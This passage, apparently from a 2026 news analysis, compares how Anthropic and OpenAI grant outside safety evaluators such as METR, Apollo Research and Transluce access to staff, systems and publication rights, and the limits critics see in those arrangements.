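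Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. On October 15 it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six team members have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Other evaluators get less; for example, SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report, needs approval to publish.

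Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Six people could not review everything, but many of the disputes about exploits are small enough for them to examine. For example, they could draw a random sample of Anthropic's unpatched findings without reading every internal document.

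METR's November assessment found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted by ETV Bharat, said that the work had started well before the September commitment and was separate from it. He accepted that the redactions make METR's conclusions harder to check, but argued that the missing details would show rivals how to speed up. His argument is about information hazards, but the redactions also protect trade secrets, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material each reason covers.

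OpenAI has delivered less so far. On November 16 it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

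The evaluators have been open about their limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, has announced in advance what it will study, and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's rule that it can publish what OpenAI staff say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

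OpenAI's staff may also be reluctant to talk. In October the company fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Colleagues who believe his account will probably be less candid with the next evaluators.

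By late November neither programme appeared to have published an assessment, and none of the work announced at OpenAI concerns exploit development. OpenAI says the first phase focuses on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. Transluce also cannot publish results about unreleased OpenAI models. Under those terms, an evaluator who had tested Astra in August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability, could not have published the results until the model came out.
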